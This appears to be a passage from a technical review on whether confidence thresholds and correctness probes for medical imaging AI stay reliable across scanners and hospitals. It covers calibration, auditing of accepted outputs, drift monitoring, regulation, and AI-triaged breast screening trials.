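*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) measured the accuracy and calibration of white blood cell classifiers built on 15 pretrained image networks. Each was a simple classifier trained on one network's features, using images from one type of scanner. All 15 were almost perfect on new images from that source. On three other collections, which used different scanners or a smartphone attached to a microscope, F1 averaged over five cell types fell by 34% to 72%. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.004 to 0.35, and the classifiers gave wrong answers with high confidence.

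The best network on the original images ranked tenth of 15 on one of the new collections. Zhang and colleagues saw a smaller reversal when they moved two chest X-ray classifiers from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR. For detecting a collapsed lung, DenseNet had the higher AUROC on CheXpert (0.935 against 0.914) but the lower one on MIMIC-CXR (0.810 against 0.836), though the CheXpert comparison used only 202 images. The model that does best at the original hospital may therefore not do best at another.

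In the liver study, Pritha and colleagues fixed the cropping fault, then trained models on two scanners and tested them on the third. Given two patients, the main model ranked the one with more advanced scarring higher with a probability of 0.646, down from 0.750 when the training data included every scanner. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, it was no more accurate for cirrhosis than calling every patient free of it. Tuning the cutoff on the held-out scanner's own labels raised accuracy from 0.391 to 0.739 on one scanner, but only from 0.618 to 0.643 on another.

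In breast pathology, a threshold failed in the other direction, by clearing too few benign slides. Hernandez, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions*, set a threshold to catch at least 94% of slides with an atypical or malignant lesion. At a hospital in Granada with a different make of scanner, the system still caught them, but the share of benign slides it cleared fell from about half to between 0% and 7%, depending on which of four pretrained networks it used. On a public collection from another country, the share fell from 50% to 22%.

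To test whether the mix of cases caused the drop, Hernandez and colleagues reweighted the original slides to match the Granada cases. This gave a predicted AUROC of 0.77 to 0.83 for separating benign from atypical slides. The actual AUROC was 0.45 to 0.60, so the mix of cases explained little of the drop. These figures are rough because Granada had only 15 atypical slides. The study measured classification and a fixed threshold, not a separate confidence score.

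The thyroid study did test a complete gate, but its main confidence score was disagreement among five models, so the result doesn't directly apply to a single pass. Sadib and colleagues froze the models, calibration and thresholds, then applied them to a second dataset. The AUROC for cancer fell from 0.938 to 0.787, ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.190, and the share of images sent to a radiologist rose from 31.1% to 83.7%. Some of the shift may have come from how the images were prepared, since nodules were marked with boxes in one dataset and outlines in the other.

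A threshold that refers nearly every case wastes time but leaves decisions to clinicians. The edema threshold at Stanford failed in the more dangerous direction and referred too few cases. A hospital can't tell in advance which failure it will get, and a low referral rate at a new site doesn't by itself show that the threshold is safe.

Changing hospitals had a smaller effect on lymph node slides from CAMELYON17, which come from several hospitals. Pritha and colleagues trained simple classifiers on features from three pretrained networks, holding out one hospital at a time. With the two networks built for pathology, the AUROC for tumour was 0.977 and 0.957, slightly below the 0.990 and 0.985 reached when all hospitals were included in training. The study tested tumour detection, so it doesn't show whether a gate would have accepted the right answers.

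### Direct tests on medical VLMs

No published study appears to have tested a hidden-state correctness probe on a clinical VLM at a second hospital or on a different scanner. Most of the evidence on new sites comes from image classifiers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues transferred probes from everyday pictures to medical questions. That is a bigger change in some ways, but their test doesn't isolate the effect of changing the hospital or scanner.

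In the closest test, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability*, adapted the smaller MedGemma model with yes/no questions about MIMIC-CXR images, then tested it on 861 questions from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The confidence score, the entropy of the yes/no token probabilities from one pass, detected errors with an AUROC of 0.862. Accepting the 80% of answers with the lowest entropy reduced the error rate from 8.6% to 3.3%, and 88.5% of answers could be accepted at a 5% error rate.

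These results are good, but they don't show whether a threshold chosen at one hospital works at another, because the 88.5% came from a threshold chosen on PadChest rather than carried over from MIMIC-CXR. The adapted model was also more accurate on PadChest (91.4%) than on the MIMIC-CXR questions (80.6%), so the study didn't test what happens when accuracy falls. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend resetting the threshold at each site.

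Some of their other versions of MedGemma did much worse on PadChest than on MIMIC-CXR. Five copies that differed only in the random starting point for training were 78% to 87% accurate on MIMIC-CXR and 52% to 92% accurate on PadChest. A version with changes to every layer of the language model fell from 84.2% accuracy to 66.2%. Its confidence was useful on MIMIC-CXR, where its average selective risk over all coverage levels was 0.065 against an error rate of 0.158. On PadChest, its average selective risk was 0.362, slightly worse than the 0.338 expected from accepting answers at random. A good result for one adapted model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both started from the same MedGemma.

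Yu and colleagues measured how often VLMs agreed with each site's labels. When they asked the smaller MedGemma model whether each of six findings was present, it reported none in 21,862 usable judgments on PadChest. CheXagent, a VLM built for chest X-rays, missed every labelled case of five of the six findings on PadChest, but only 8% to 44% on MIMIC-CXR.

Each of the six findings was present in at most 9.3% of the labelled PadChest cases, so a gate could accept all of those "no" answers with a fairly low selective risk and still miss every patient who had one of the findings.

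The prompt also mattered. MedGemma was silent on PadChest only when asked to describe all the findings together, not when asked one yes/no question at a time. A threshold set with one prompt may therefore not work with another, even at the same hospital.

Labelling differences don't account for all of this. MedGemma and CheXagent were tested on the same images and labels, yet of the 17 significant differences between sites in how often the models reported absent findings, only 6 appeared in both models. CheXagent's yes/no probabilities also ranked the PadChest findings better than chance (AUROC 0.692), so its written answers left out information that its probabilities contained.

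### Scanner information in hidden states

Anything that shifts the numbers in a hidden state can shift a probe's score. Suppose a new scanner adds the same vector $d$ to every hidden state $h$. The log-odds from a logistic probe become:

$$w \cdot (h+d) + b = (w \cdot h + b) + w \cdot d$$

Every score moves by the same amount, $w \cdot d$. If that amount is 1.5, an output with a confidence of 0.80 now has 0.95. It would pass a threshold of 0.90 and skip review, although the answer is no better. The ranking stays the same unless the scanner affects some images more than others, in which case $d$ varies and the ranking can change too.

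Image features do carry this information. A classifier in the breast study distinguished Granada slides from the original ones with an AUROC of 1.00, even from patches of fat, which contain nothing relevant to the diagnosis. Pritha and colleagues identified the liver scanner with an AUROC of 0.935 to 0.998. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that slides tend to cluster by scanner when plotted by their features. A VLM builds its hidden states partly from features like these, so probes on those states probably have the same problem. However, these studies did not measure it in a VLM.

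The obvious remedy is to find the direction $u$ that separates the scanners, scaled to length 1, and remove it from each feature vector:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Hernandez and colleagues erased the direction that separated the two hospitals and retrained the classifier. They had good reason to expect this to work, because the benign slides had shifted almost exactly along that direction (a cosine of 0.98, where 1 is perfect alignment). They also tried matching the mean and spread of each feature to the original slides. With three of the four networks, either correction raised the share of benign slides cleared by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The share rose more with the fourth, but its sensitivity fell to 0.87 and 0.89. Correcting the colours didn't help reliably, and on the public collection it lowered the share cleared from 22% to 15%.

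CAMELYON17 gives an even clearer example of removal without improvement. Pritha and colleagues standardised the features separately for each hospital and repeated their tests.

| AUROC | DINOv2 | Phikon | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hospital, before | 0.978 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Identifying the hospital, after | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.314 |
| Detecting tumour at a new hospital, before | 0.877 | 0.977 | 0.957 |
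| Detecting tumour at a new hospital, after | 0.872 | 0.929 | 0.925 |

A classifier with no features also got an AUROC of about 0.31 in this test, so a simple classifier could no longer identify the hospital at all. Tumour detection still got worse with both pathology networks. Perhaps the average slide at a hospital depends on how much tumour its slides contain, so subtracting that average also removes some of the useful signal. In the liver data, how easily a classifier could identify the scanner didn't predict how well a model would transfer.

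Results from the scanner-sensitivity study were more encouraging. Training an extra layer to make features vary less between scanners improved the AUROC for predicting EGFR mutations with all five networks. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, learned a correction from slides scanned on more than one machine. The correction brought features from different scanners 16% to 39% closer together, but its effect on accuracy or confidence remains to be shown. Neither result involves a correctness probe.

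Hidden states can also reflect how a hospital treats its patients. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a probe on the medical VLM Lingshu detected collapsed lungs with an AUROC of 0.786. The AUROC fell to 0.598 when the positive cases included only patients without a chest drain, so the probe had partly detected the drain. On another collection, SIIM, the AUROC was 0.851, which suggests the model does represent the disease. This probe predicted whether a lung had collapsed, not whether the model's answer was right, but a correctness probe could also rely on chest drains. It would then be most misleading for patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

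### Corrections before the gate goes into use

Reusing the temperature setting from the old hospital is the easiest correction, but it doesn't work well. In the blood-cell study, it reduced ECE at the new sites only from 0.35 to 0.32. The classifiers were already well calibrated on the old data, so that data showed no problem to correct. A temperature fitted on labels from the new site brought ECE down to 0.07. Similarly, Sadanandan and Behzadan fitted a temperature on 15% of the PadChest questions, which lowered ECE on the rest from 0.111 to 0.036.

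A temperature fitted at one hospital can also raise confidence in wrong answers at another. Zhang and colleagues fitted temperatures of about 0.75 to 0.82 on CheXpert, where their classifiers were underconfident. A temperature below 1 raises confidence in every answer. On MIMIC-CXR, the average confidence of one classifier's wrong answers about fluid around the lung rose from 0.721 to 0.764, while ECE stayed at 0.181. With a fixed confidence cutoff, the gate would have accepted more errors.

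Some corrections need only unlabelled images from the new site. The simplest subtracts the average feature vector of the new images and divides by the spread of their features. Sharma and Tapadiva found that this helped when every cell type was equally common but reduced F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 on realistic blood samples, where most white cells are neutrophils. The average is then close to the feature vector of a typical neutrophil, so subtracting it removes much of the information that identifies neutrophils.

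Their alternative first uses the old classifier to guess each cell's type. It then averages the features within each guessed type and gives every type equal weight:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\mu_c$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for type $c$, and $C$ is the set of types the classifier found. This raised average F1 in all 18 combinations of site and cell mix, by 0.059 on average. It lowered ECE only from 0.35 to 0.29, so it can't replace local labels for a gate that depends on confidence.

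When a vendor's interface gives only a "yes" or "no", the hospital can still use local labels to estimate how reliable each type of answer is. Yu and colleagues counted right answers separately for each site, finding and answer. If $y$ of $n$ local answers of one type are right, the estimate is:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come mostly from other hospitals and keep a few local cases from having too much influence. With $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 2$, three right answers out of six give 0.69 instead of 0.50. For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, using 200 local labels reduced calibration error to 0.078, from 0.366 when every answer got the same overall rate. Most of the advantage over methods that borrowed more from other hospitals came from that one site. Ranges meant to contain the true count 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time, so the estimates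 were less certain than they looked. The method also gives every "no" about edema the same number, so it can't identify the patients whose "no" is doubtful.

If a score varies by patient, then before adjusting anything the hospital should check, separately for each finding, whether the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones. If it does, the hospital can reset the cutoff between "yes" and "no" on local cases and then certify a new acceptance threshold. The threshold comes second because moving the cutoff changes both the answers and their distance from the cutoff.

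A new threshold won't help much if the ranking has failed. In Granada, Hernandez and colleagues reset the threshold using 100 local slides but couldn't restore the original performance, because the benign slides' scores were too similar to those of the atypical ones. A hospital in this position would need to retrain the probe or the model on its own cases, and have clinicians read every output in the meantime.

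## Auditing accepted outputs and responding to change

In daily use, the hospital learns whether the model was right only when the gate refers an output to a clinician, because no one reads the accepted outputs. In the first section's example, clinicians would see the 60 errors among the 200 referred outputs. Errors among the 800 accepted outputs could rise from 40 to 80 without any visible change in the referred ones.

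Some accepted errors are discovered when a patient returns with worse symptoms or another doctor opens the scan, but that can take months, and many are never discovered. Retraining the probe on referred cases wouldn't help, because those cases include no confident errors. So the hospital has to pay specialists to read a random sample of accepted outputs. The software should draw the sample after the gate decides, and the specialists should not know that the gate accepted the case.

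If the gate only decides which cases get a second reader, the first clinician's reading provides a label for every case. That label is weaker evidence than an audit, because a clinician who saw the AI's answer may have accepted it without forming an independent judgment.

### What a random audit can detect

Take a gate that accepts 2,000 outputs a month with a 5% tolerance. The hospital audits 5% of them, which is 100 outputs, and raises an alarm at 10 or more errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of an alarm is:

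$$\Pr(\text{alarm}) = \sum_{k=10}^{100}\binom{100}{k}p^k(1-p)^{100-k}$$

At an error rate of 5%, the chance of an alarm in any given month is 2.8%, or about one false alarm every three years. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the chance of an alarm is only 55%, so the increase has a 45% chance of going unnoticed that month. A month without an alarm is also weak evidence that the error rate is still low. Five errors in 100 outputs is what a 5% rate predicts, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is then 10.2%.

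A larger audit helps a good deal. The alarm levels below all keep false alarms under 3%.

| Outputs audited | Alarm at | False alarm at 5% | Catches a rise to 7.5% | Catches a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 errors | 2.8% | 22% | 55% |
| 200 | 17 errors | 2.4% | 33% | 79% |
| 300 | 23 errors | 2.9% | 49% | 93% |

The 300 outputs can come from auditing 15% of one month's accepted outputs or from pooling three months at 5%. Pooling requires no extra auditing, but it is slow to detect a sudden change. If the error rate doubles overnight, the first pooled count includes two months from before the change and detects it about 27% of the time, half as often as the single-month rule. The chance rises to 69% in the second month and 93% in the third. Pooling is better for detecting small or gradual rises, so a hospital could run both rules and accept a few more false alarms.

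At a 10% error rate, the gate accepts 200 wrong outputs a month instead of 100, and a 5% audit finds only about five of the extra hundred. The single-month alarm takes 1.8 months on average to trigger, by which time the gate has accepted about 180 extra wrong outputs. There is a 9% chance that the alarm will not trigger for three months, which would let through 300 extra wrong outputs. Auditing 300 outputs every month reduces the average number of extra wrong outputs accepted before the alarm to about 110, but requires 200 more specialist readings a month.

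Some monitoring tools have default alarm thresholds that are too loose for this purpose. *ReclAIm* (2025), a system for monitoring and correcting imaging AI, triggers an alarm by default when performance falls by 5%. If accepted outputs are 95% accurate, accuracy will have dropped to about 90% by then, and the error rate will have roughly doubled.

All of this assumes that specialists read the audited cases promptly. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm based on a fall in precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, at 300 cases a day. When labels arrived a week late, the alarm lagged by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With delays of months to years, which the paper describes as realistic for mental-health outcomes, the alarm had not sounded by the time the simulation ended. A hospital that waited for patient outcomes instead of having specialists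 reread images would have the same problem.

Random sampling also finds few rare, dangerous errors. If 2% of patients have a collapsed lung, an audit of 100 outputs will include about two of them. The hospital can audit high-risk groups more heavily and correct for this in the overall estimate:

$$\hat{R} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\cdot\frac{k_g}{n_g}$$

Here $N_g$ is the number of accepted outputs in group $g$, $N$ is the total, and specialists found $k_g$ errors among the $n_g$ they audited. Suppose 200 of the 2,000 accepted outputs come from intensive care, and specialists audit 50 of those and 50 of the rest. If they find five errors in intensive care and one elsewhere, the estimated overall error rate is 2.8%, although 6% of the audited outputs were wrong. The audit also finds a 10% error rate in intensive care, which a purely random sample would probably have missed. Each group then needs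 its own alarm level.

### Signals that need no labels

The hospital has every score, image and scanner record on the day of the scan, without needing any specialist time. It can use these data to detect a change quickly, but they don't measure errors.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Referral rate | More or fewer scores falling below the threshold | Errors whose scores stay high |
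| Distribution of scores | Shifts on either side of the threshold | A change in how often a given score is right |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | Images unlike the labelled cases | Ordinary-looking images that the model gets wrong |
| Scanner metadata | The date of an equipment or software change | New patient groups, unrecorded settings |

The referral rate is easy to measure precisely, but a real change in it is hard to interpret. With 2,500 outputs a month and a usual rate of 20%, chance alone rarely moves the rate by more than two percentage points. A higher rate may mean that the gate is correctly referring harder patients, and a lower one may mean that patients are easier or that a scanner is inflating every score. In the previous section's example, selective risk almost quadrupled while coverage fell by only about three points.

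A lower flag rate can mean that a system is missing more cases. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to a commercial AI system's scores on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The system flagged 23.5% of images from Siemens machines but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines. It caught 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and 65.7% of those on Philips images. Philips machines took a quarter of the mammograms but accounted for 12 of the 16 screening-detected cancers that the system failed to flag.

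A hospital can monitor the distribution of scores by comparing this month's scores with those from the period when it set the threshold. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) simulated this for several imaging sites. Separate monitors for each site detected drift better than one central monitor, with F1 higher by 1.4% to 10.3%. When a site had no reference data, the best method reached an F1 of 74.3%. These results are a reason to keep a separate score history for each site, but the study measured how well the monitors detected drift and did not test whether they detected harm.

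A new model version can also change which cases get high scores without changing the overall distribution much. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a mammography AI on the same 117,709 examinations. The share with the highest risk score rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. But of 200 cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, the new version moved 23 into the top score and 24 out of it.

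A common detector of unfamiliar inputs measures how far an image's feature vector $h$ lies from the average $\mu$ of the labelled cases, allowing for their spread $\Sigma$:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

A single pass of the model gives $h$, and a new scanner may raise $D$ within a few images. This rise doesn't mean the model has started making mistakes. On the lymph node slides in the previous section, a classifier could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the features, but tumour detection was only slightly worse at a new hospital. Conversely, an image of a small tumour from a familiar scanner may have an ordinary $D$.

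In the simulation study, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. There were false alerts before any drift began, partly because the study checked 22 input features at every step. If 22 independent checks each have a 1% false alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm about 20% of the time. Alerts for harmless shifts are also common. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, notes that monitors of this kind can detect shifts that have no effect on performance. It therefore makes sense to audit more outputs in the week of an unexplained alert, but not to audit fewer because a month has passed without one.

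### Changes in breast screening

The best-documented cases of drifting scores come from mammography. The systems there score the risk of cancer rather than confidence in their own answers, but a fixed threshold is equally vulnerable to a shift in either score.

At a Scottish screening service, a software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the share of women a commercial AI system would have recalled for further tests. The monthly rate was between 8% and 13% before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% after it. The AI itself had not changed, and the human first readers' recall rate hardly changed. The machines were upgraded on different dates, and the AI's recall rate for each machine jumped when that machine was upgraded, so the cause could be traced using the image headers. The system then needed a separate threshold for each software version.

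Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography AI at two London screening services in 2023 without affecting care. They had set the initial thresholds using images from 2016. The AI flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the team adjusted the thresholds, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%.

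The AI's AUROC for cancer was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it still ranked cases as well as before and only the threshold had stopped working. Newer equipment may partly explain this. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues also warn that results varied so much from week to week that drift is hard to spot where cancer is rare. They noticed this shift because it was large and produced too many recalls, which people complain about, whereas the Philips machines in Switzerland produced too few.

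Setting a separate threshold for each manufacturer helped somewhat in the Swiss data. Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold for Philips images from 23 to 16 and raised it to 37 for Siemens and 30 for GE. The share of all mammograms flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and sensitivity on Philips images rose to 77.1%. That sensitivity is still poor and probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same images. They also raise the option of withdrawing the AI from some machines.

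A hospital can trace such problems only if it has kept the right records. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven settings, including machine version, tube voltage, X-ray exposure and compression force. These seven are a reasonable starting list for mammograms. For a gate, the hospital also needs to log the AI model's version, the prompt and the threshold. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes hospital software in which every model has a versioned label with the date of its last revalidation. The software doesn't show clinicians a model's results without this label.

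### When the confidence signal weakens

A shift can damage the model, the confidence signal or both. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, measured the two separately for a model that traces blood vessels in retinal photographs by labelling each pixel as vessel or background. Dice, the usual accuracy measure for this task, is twice the overlap between the model's tracing and the expert's, divided by their combined area. The AUROC here is the chance that a mislabelled pixel has higher uncertainty than a correctly labelled one. Maganti added noise and blur to the images, and in the strong version also cut their resolution fourfold.

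| Degradation | Dice | AUROC of the uncertainty | Reduction in error rate from deferring uncertain pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.764 | 0.765 | 45.6% |
| Mild | 0.517 | 0.648 | 7.9% |
| Strong | 0.186 | 0.655 | 25.0% |

Under strong degradation, the uncertainty estimate's AUROC fell from 0.265 above chance to 0.155 above chance, a loss of 42%. Maganti concludes that uncertainty holds up better than segmentation because AUROC fell by only 14% while Dice fell by about 75%, but the 14% figure understates the loss because it ignores that chance is an AUROC of 0.5. Even mild degradation made deferral nearly useless.

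Based on these results, the paper recommends that the hospital keep checking the AUROC on a small labelled set and, if it drops below about 0.70, switch from referring individual pixels to flagging whole images. That seems sensible as a warning level, but the evidence for 0.70 is limited. It comes from two artificial degradations and 20 test images, and the uncertainty estimates came from repeated runs of the model, not a single pass. Maganti also didn't test whether whole-image ranking still worked on the degraded images. At a Dice of 0.186, few of the segmentations can be good, so a clinician should review every image.

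Real changes of dataset had smaller effects. On two other retinal datasets, Dice fell from 0.791 to about 0.73, while the AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835.

A gate that refers whole cases needs the same check on its ranking, and the labels for it are already there. Clinicians have read every referred case, and specialists have read one accepted case in 20. Each audited case therefore has to count 20 times:

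$$\widehat{\text{AUROC}} = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j\,\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_i w_j}$$

Here $i$ runs over right outputs and $j$ over wrong ones, $s$ is the score, and ties count half. The weight $w$ is 1 for a referred case and 20 for an audited one. Leaving out the weights can make the score look worse than it is. In the first section's example, the two-valued score had an AUROC of 0.72. A 5% audit of its 800 accepted outputs would find about 38 right and two wrong, and combining those with the 200 referred cases without weights gives an AUROC of 0.59. Even with the weights, an estimate that depends on two audited errors is very rough, so the hospital should pool several months of audits.

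### The order of response

Some events should stop automatic acceptance before any alarm sounds:

- a new scanner or imaging protocol
- an update to the scanner's software, or to any software that crops or converts images on the way to the model
- a new version of the AI model, a compressed copy of it, or a new prompt
- a new patient group, such as intensive-care patients when the labelled cases were outpatients

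An audit alarm should have the same effect. The hospital can then work through four steps.

1. **Suspend automatic acceptance.** Every output from the affected scanner or patient group goes to a clinician. The model keeps running, and the software keeps recording its scores. For a planned upgrade, the suspension should start on the day of the change.
2. **Label new cases.** Specialists read a random sample of all new outputs, including those the old threshold would have referred. At 2,500 outputs a month, 500 cases is about six days' work for the scanner, though rather more for the specialists.
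3. **Reset the threshold.** If the score still ranks right answers above wrong ones for each finding, the hospital certifies a new threshold on the new labels. If no threshold passes, the gate stays off.
4. **Retrain the probe if the ranking has gone.** The new probe and the new threshold need separate labelled cases. A new version of the AI model will usually need a new probe in any case.

If the hospital skips to the third step, which takes only minutes, it will be guessing how far to move the threshold because it has no new labels. The London team could start from recall rates because it knew roughly what they should be and its AI had no influence on care. But nobody knows the right referral rate for a gate on a new scanner.

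If a new probe isn't enough, the model needs retraining. In *Robust by Design*, Daouk, Becker and colleagues (2026) added new images to a kidney-biopsy classifier's training data under a rule that limits the loss on any performance measure to 5%. Accuracy stayed at about 89% and the AUROC at about 0.92. A hospital would want such a limit for each important finding. After any restart, it makes sense to audit a much larger share of accepted outputs for the first few weeks.

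Someone must have the authority to start a response. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that Marcus Schabacker, head of the US healthcare-safety nonprofit ECRI, urged hospitals buying AI devices to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline.

### Monitoring rules in the US and EU

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical AI. Under its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make after approval, how it will test them and what effect they may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. A new threshold could qualify if the plan covers it. If not, the manufacturer has to work out whether the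 change needs a new submission.

US policy on monitoring is less settled. The FDA's guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lifetime has been in draft since January 2025, and Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency aims to finalise it in fiscal 2027. In August, the FDA (2026) sought comments on monitoring generative AI, including VLMs, after approval, but its discussion paper sets no rules. In December, ECRI (2026) announced that it had won an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use.

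In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its lifetime. The AI Act also requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them according to the manufacturer's instructions and keep their automatic logs for at least six months. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but, as in the US, a change that the manufacturer planned and documented at the first assessment does not count as one. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date.

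## What human reviewers add once a case is referred

Referring a case corrects nothing until someone reads it. In the first section's example, the gate accepted 800 outputs, of which 40 were wrong, and referred 200, of which 60 were wrong. The people who read those 200 will miss some of the errors, and now and then they will change a correct answer to a wrong one. The number of errors left at the end is:

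$$E = W_A + (1-c)\,W_R + s\,C_R$$

Here $W_A$ is the number of wrong outputs the gate accepted, $W_R$ and $C_R$ are the numbers of wrong and correct outputs it referred, $c$ is the share of referred errors that reviewers correct, and $s$ is the share of referred correct outputs that they change to wrong ones. If $c$ is 70% and $s$ is 2%, 18 of the 60 referred errors remain and reviewers add about 3 new ones. Adding the 40 errors the gate accepted gives a total of about 61.

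Without review, there would be 100 errors. If the same reviewers read 200 outputs picked at random, about 90 would remain, and if they read all 1,000, about 48 would. The gate therefore provides three-quarters of the benefit of full review with a fifth of the reading. Reading the other 800 outputs would remove 28 errors but add 15, and it would add more than it removed if reviewers introduced errors into more than 3.7% of correct outputs.

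All of this depends on reviewers thinking for themselves. If they simply accept the AI's answer on some share of the referred outputs, whether it is right or wrong, the benefit shrinks in proportion:

| Referred outputs where the reviewer defers to the AI | Referred errors left | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors, with the 40 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 | 61 |
| A quarter | 29 | 2 | 71 |
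| Half | 39 | 1 | 80 |
| All | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The 70% may also be too high for referred cases, because an image that gets a low confidence estimate may be hard for a radiologist too. If reviewers corrected only half of the referred errors, 73 would remain.

### Routing by AI score in breast screening

Breast screening is the best-tested case of using an AI score to decide who reads each scan. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The programmes also record interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, so researchers eventually learn about many of the cancers missed at screening.

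Decision referral is one way to divide the work between AI and radiologists. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) set two thresholds on an AI system's cancer score. The AI classifies exams below the lower threshold as normal and exams above the upper one as suspicious, and a radiologist decides the rest. They simulated this on about 83,000 German exams from two sites that had supplied no training data.

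On its own, the AI had lower sensitivity (84.6% against 87.2%) and specificity (91.3% against 93.4%) than the average radiologist. Combining the two still raised the radiologist's sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, because the AI was very accurate on the exams it did not refer (an AUROC of 0.982). *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) likewise finds that such a system can help radiologists even when it is no more accurate than they are.

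The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI answer, the assumption that most needs testing. It also included only cancers that screening had found, so it left out any that both readers had missed. Vara, the company that makes the AI, paid for the work.

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed a later version in routine use. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites. The AI tagged 56.7% of exams as normal, but radiologists still read them. If a radiologist called an exam unsuspicious but the AI had scored it as highly suspicious, the software showed an alert, marked the region and prompted the radiologist to look again.

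With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. They saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156, and Eisemann and colleagues don't yet know how many of those alerts had correctly flagged cancer.

Radiologists in PRAIM chose for each exam whether to use the AI software, so the study was not randomised. Some used it to read the exams tagged normal and then switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically, and their checks support the result, but a randomised comparison would be stronger evidence.

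The Swedish MASAI trial randomised 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-based triage. In the triage group, the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the exam, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, with 44% less reading in the AI group.

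*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The rate ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This rules out the 20% increase the trial had set as its limit, but doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

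In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every exam. The AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, is closer to a gate that accepts outputs unread. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI scored each exam from 1 to 10. In the AI strategy, scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every exam also went through ordinary double reading, so the trial could compare both strategies on the same 31,301 women.

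In the trial reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), the AI strategy found 228 cancers and ordinary double reading found 198. But recalls rose by 14.8% with the AI strategy, and the abstract reports that this increase failed the trial's noninferiority test.

| Trial | Women | What the AI's score decides | Cancers found per 1,000, with AI / without | Recall, with AI / without | Radiologists' readings |
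|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | 461,818 | Which exams get a "normal" tag or an alert | 6.7 / 5.7 | 3.7% / 3.8% | Not reduced by design |
| MASAI | 105,934 | One reader or two | 6.4 / 5.0 | 2.2% / 2.0% (first 80,033 women) | 44% fewer |
| AITIC | 31,301 | No reader or two | 7.3 / 6.3 | 5.5% / 4.8% | 64% fewer |

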